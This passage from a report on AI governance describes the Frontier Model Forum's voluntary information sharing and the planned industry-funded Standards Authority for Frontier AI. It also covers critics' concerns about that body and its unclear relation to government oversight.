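Governments can't rely on the exchange to keep them informed either. The Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory incident reports, because companies would share less if taking part could trigger a legal duty. That reasoning is plausible, but the separation means six competitors could know about a near-miss that no regulator has heard of. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed independent verification of safety claims, access to models and mandatory incident reporting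 among the regulatory gaps.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a new body that could fill some of these gaps. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

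Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were working to set up a safety body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to a report by The Information that 李 summarised in Chinese in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The body would set standards for pre-release safety tests and incident reporting, work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. The founders had not decided whether it would run tests itself, or how it would divide the work with the Commerce Department's testing centre. Paul Christiano, who helped write the joint papers of 2016 and 2017, was on a list of possible scientific advisers, though the organisers had not yet approached everyone on it.

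FINRA operates under a federal regulator, and the three companies wanted federal oversight for their body too. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, explains that they went ahead without it after a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The companies have not said what the body could do to a member that broke its rules.

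Critics worry about who will write those rules. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be exempt from the first round of assessments, which would save them money at first but could leave them without a say in standards they may later have to meet. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum worried more broadly that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation mainly to show that they are responding to public concern.

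The companies hoped to launch the Standards Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but no launch had been reported by early December. The White House and several leading companies had also released a separate voluntary document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, regards it as a step towards industry self-regulation. It is unclear whether the Standards Authority would help carry out that commitment or duplicate it.
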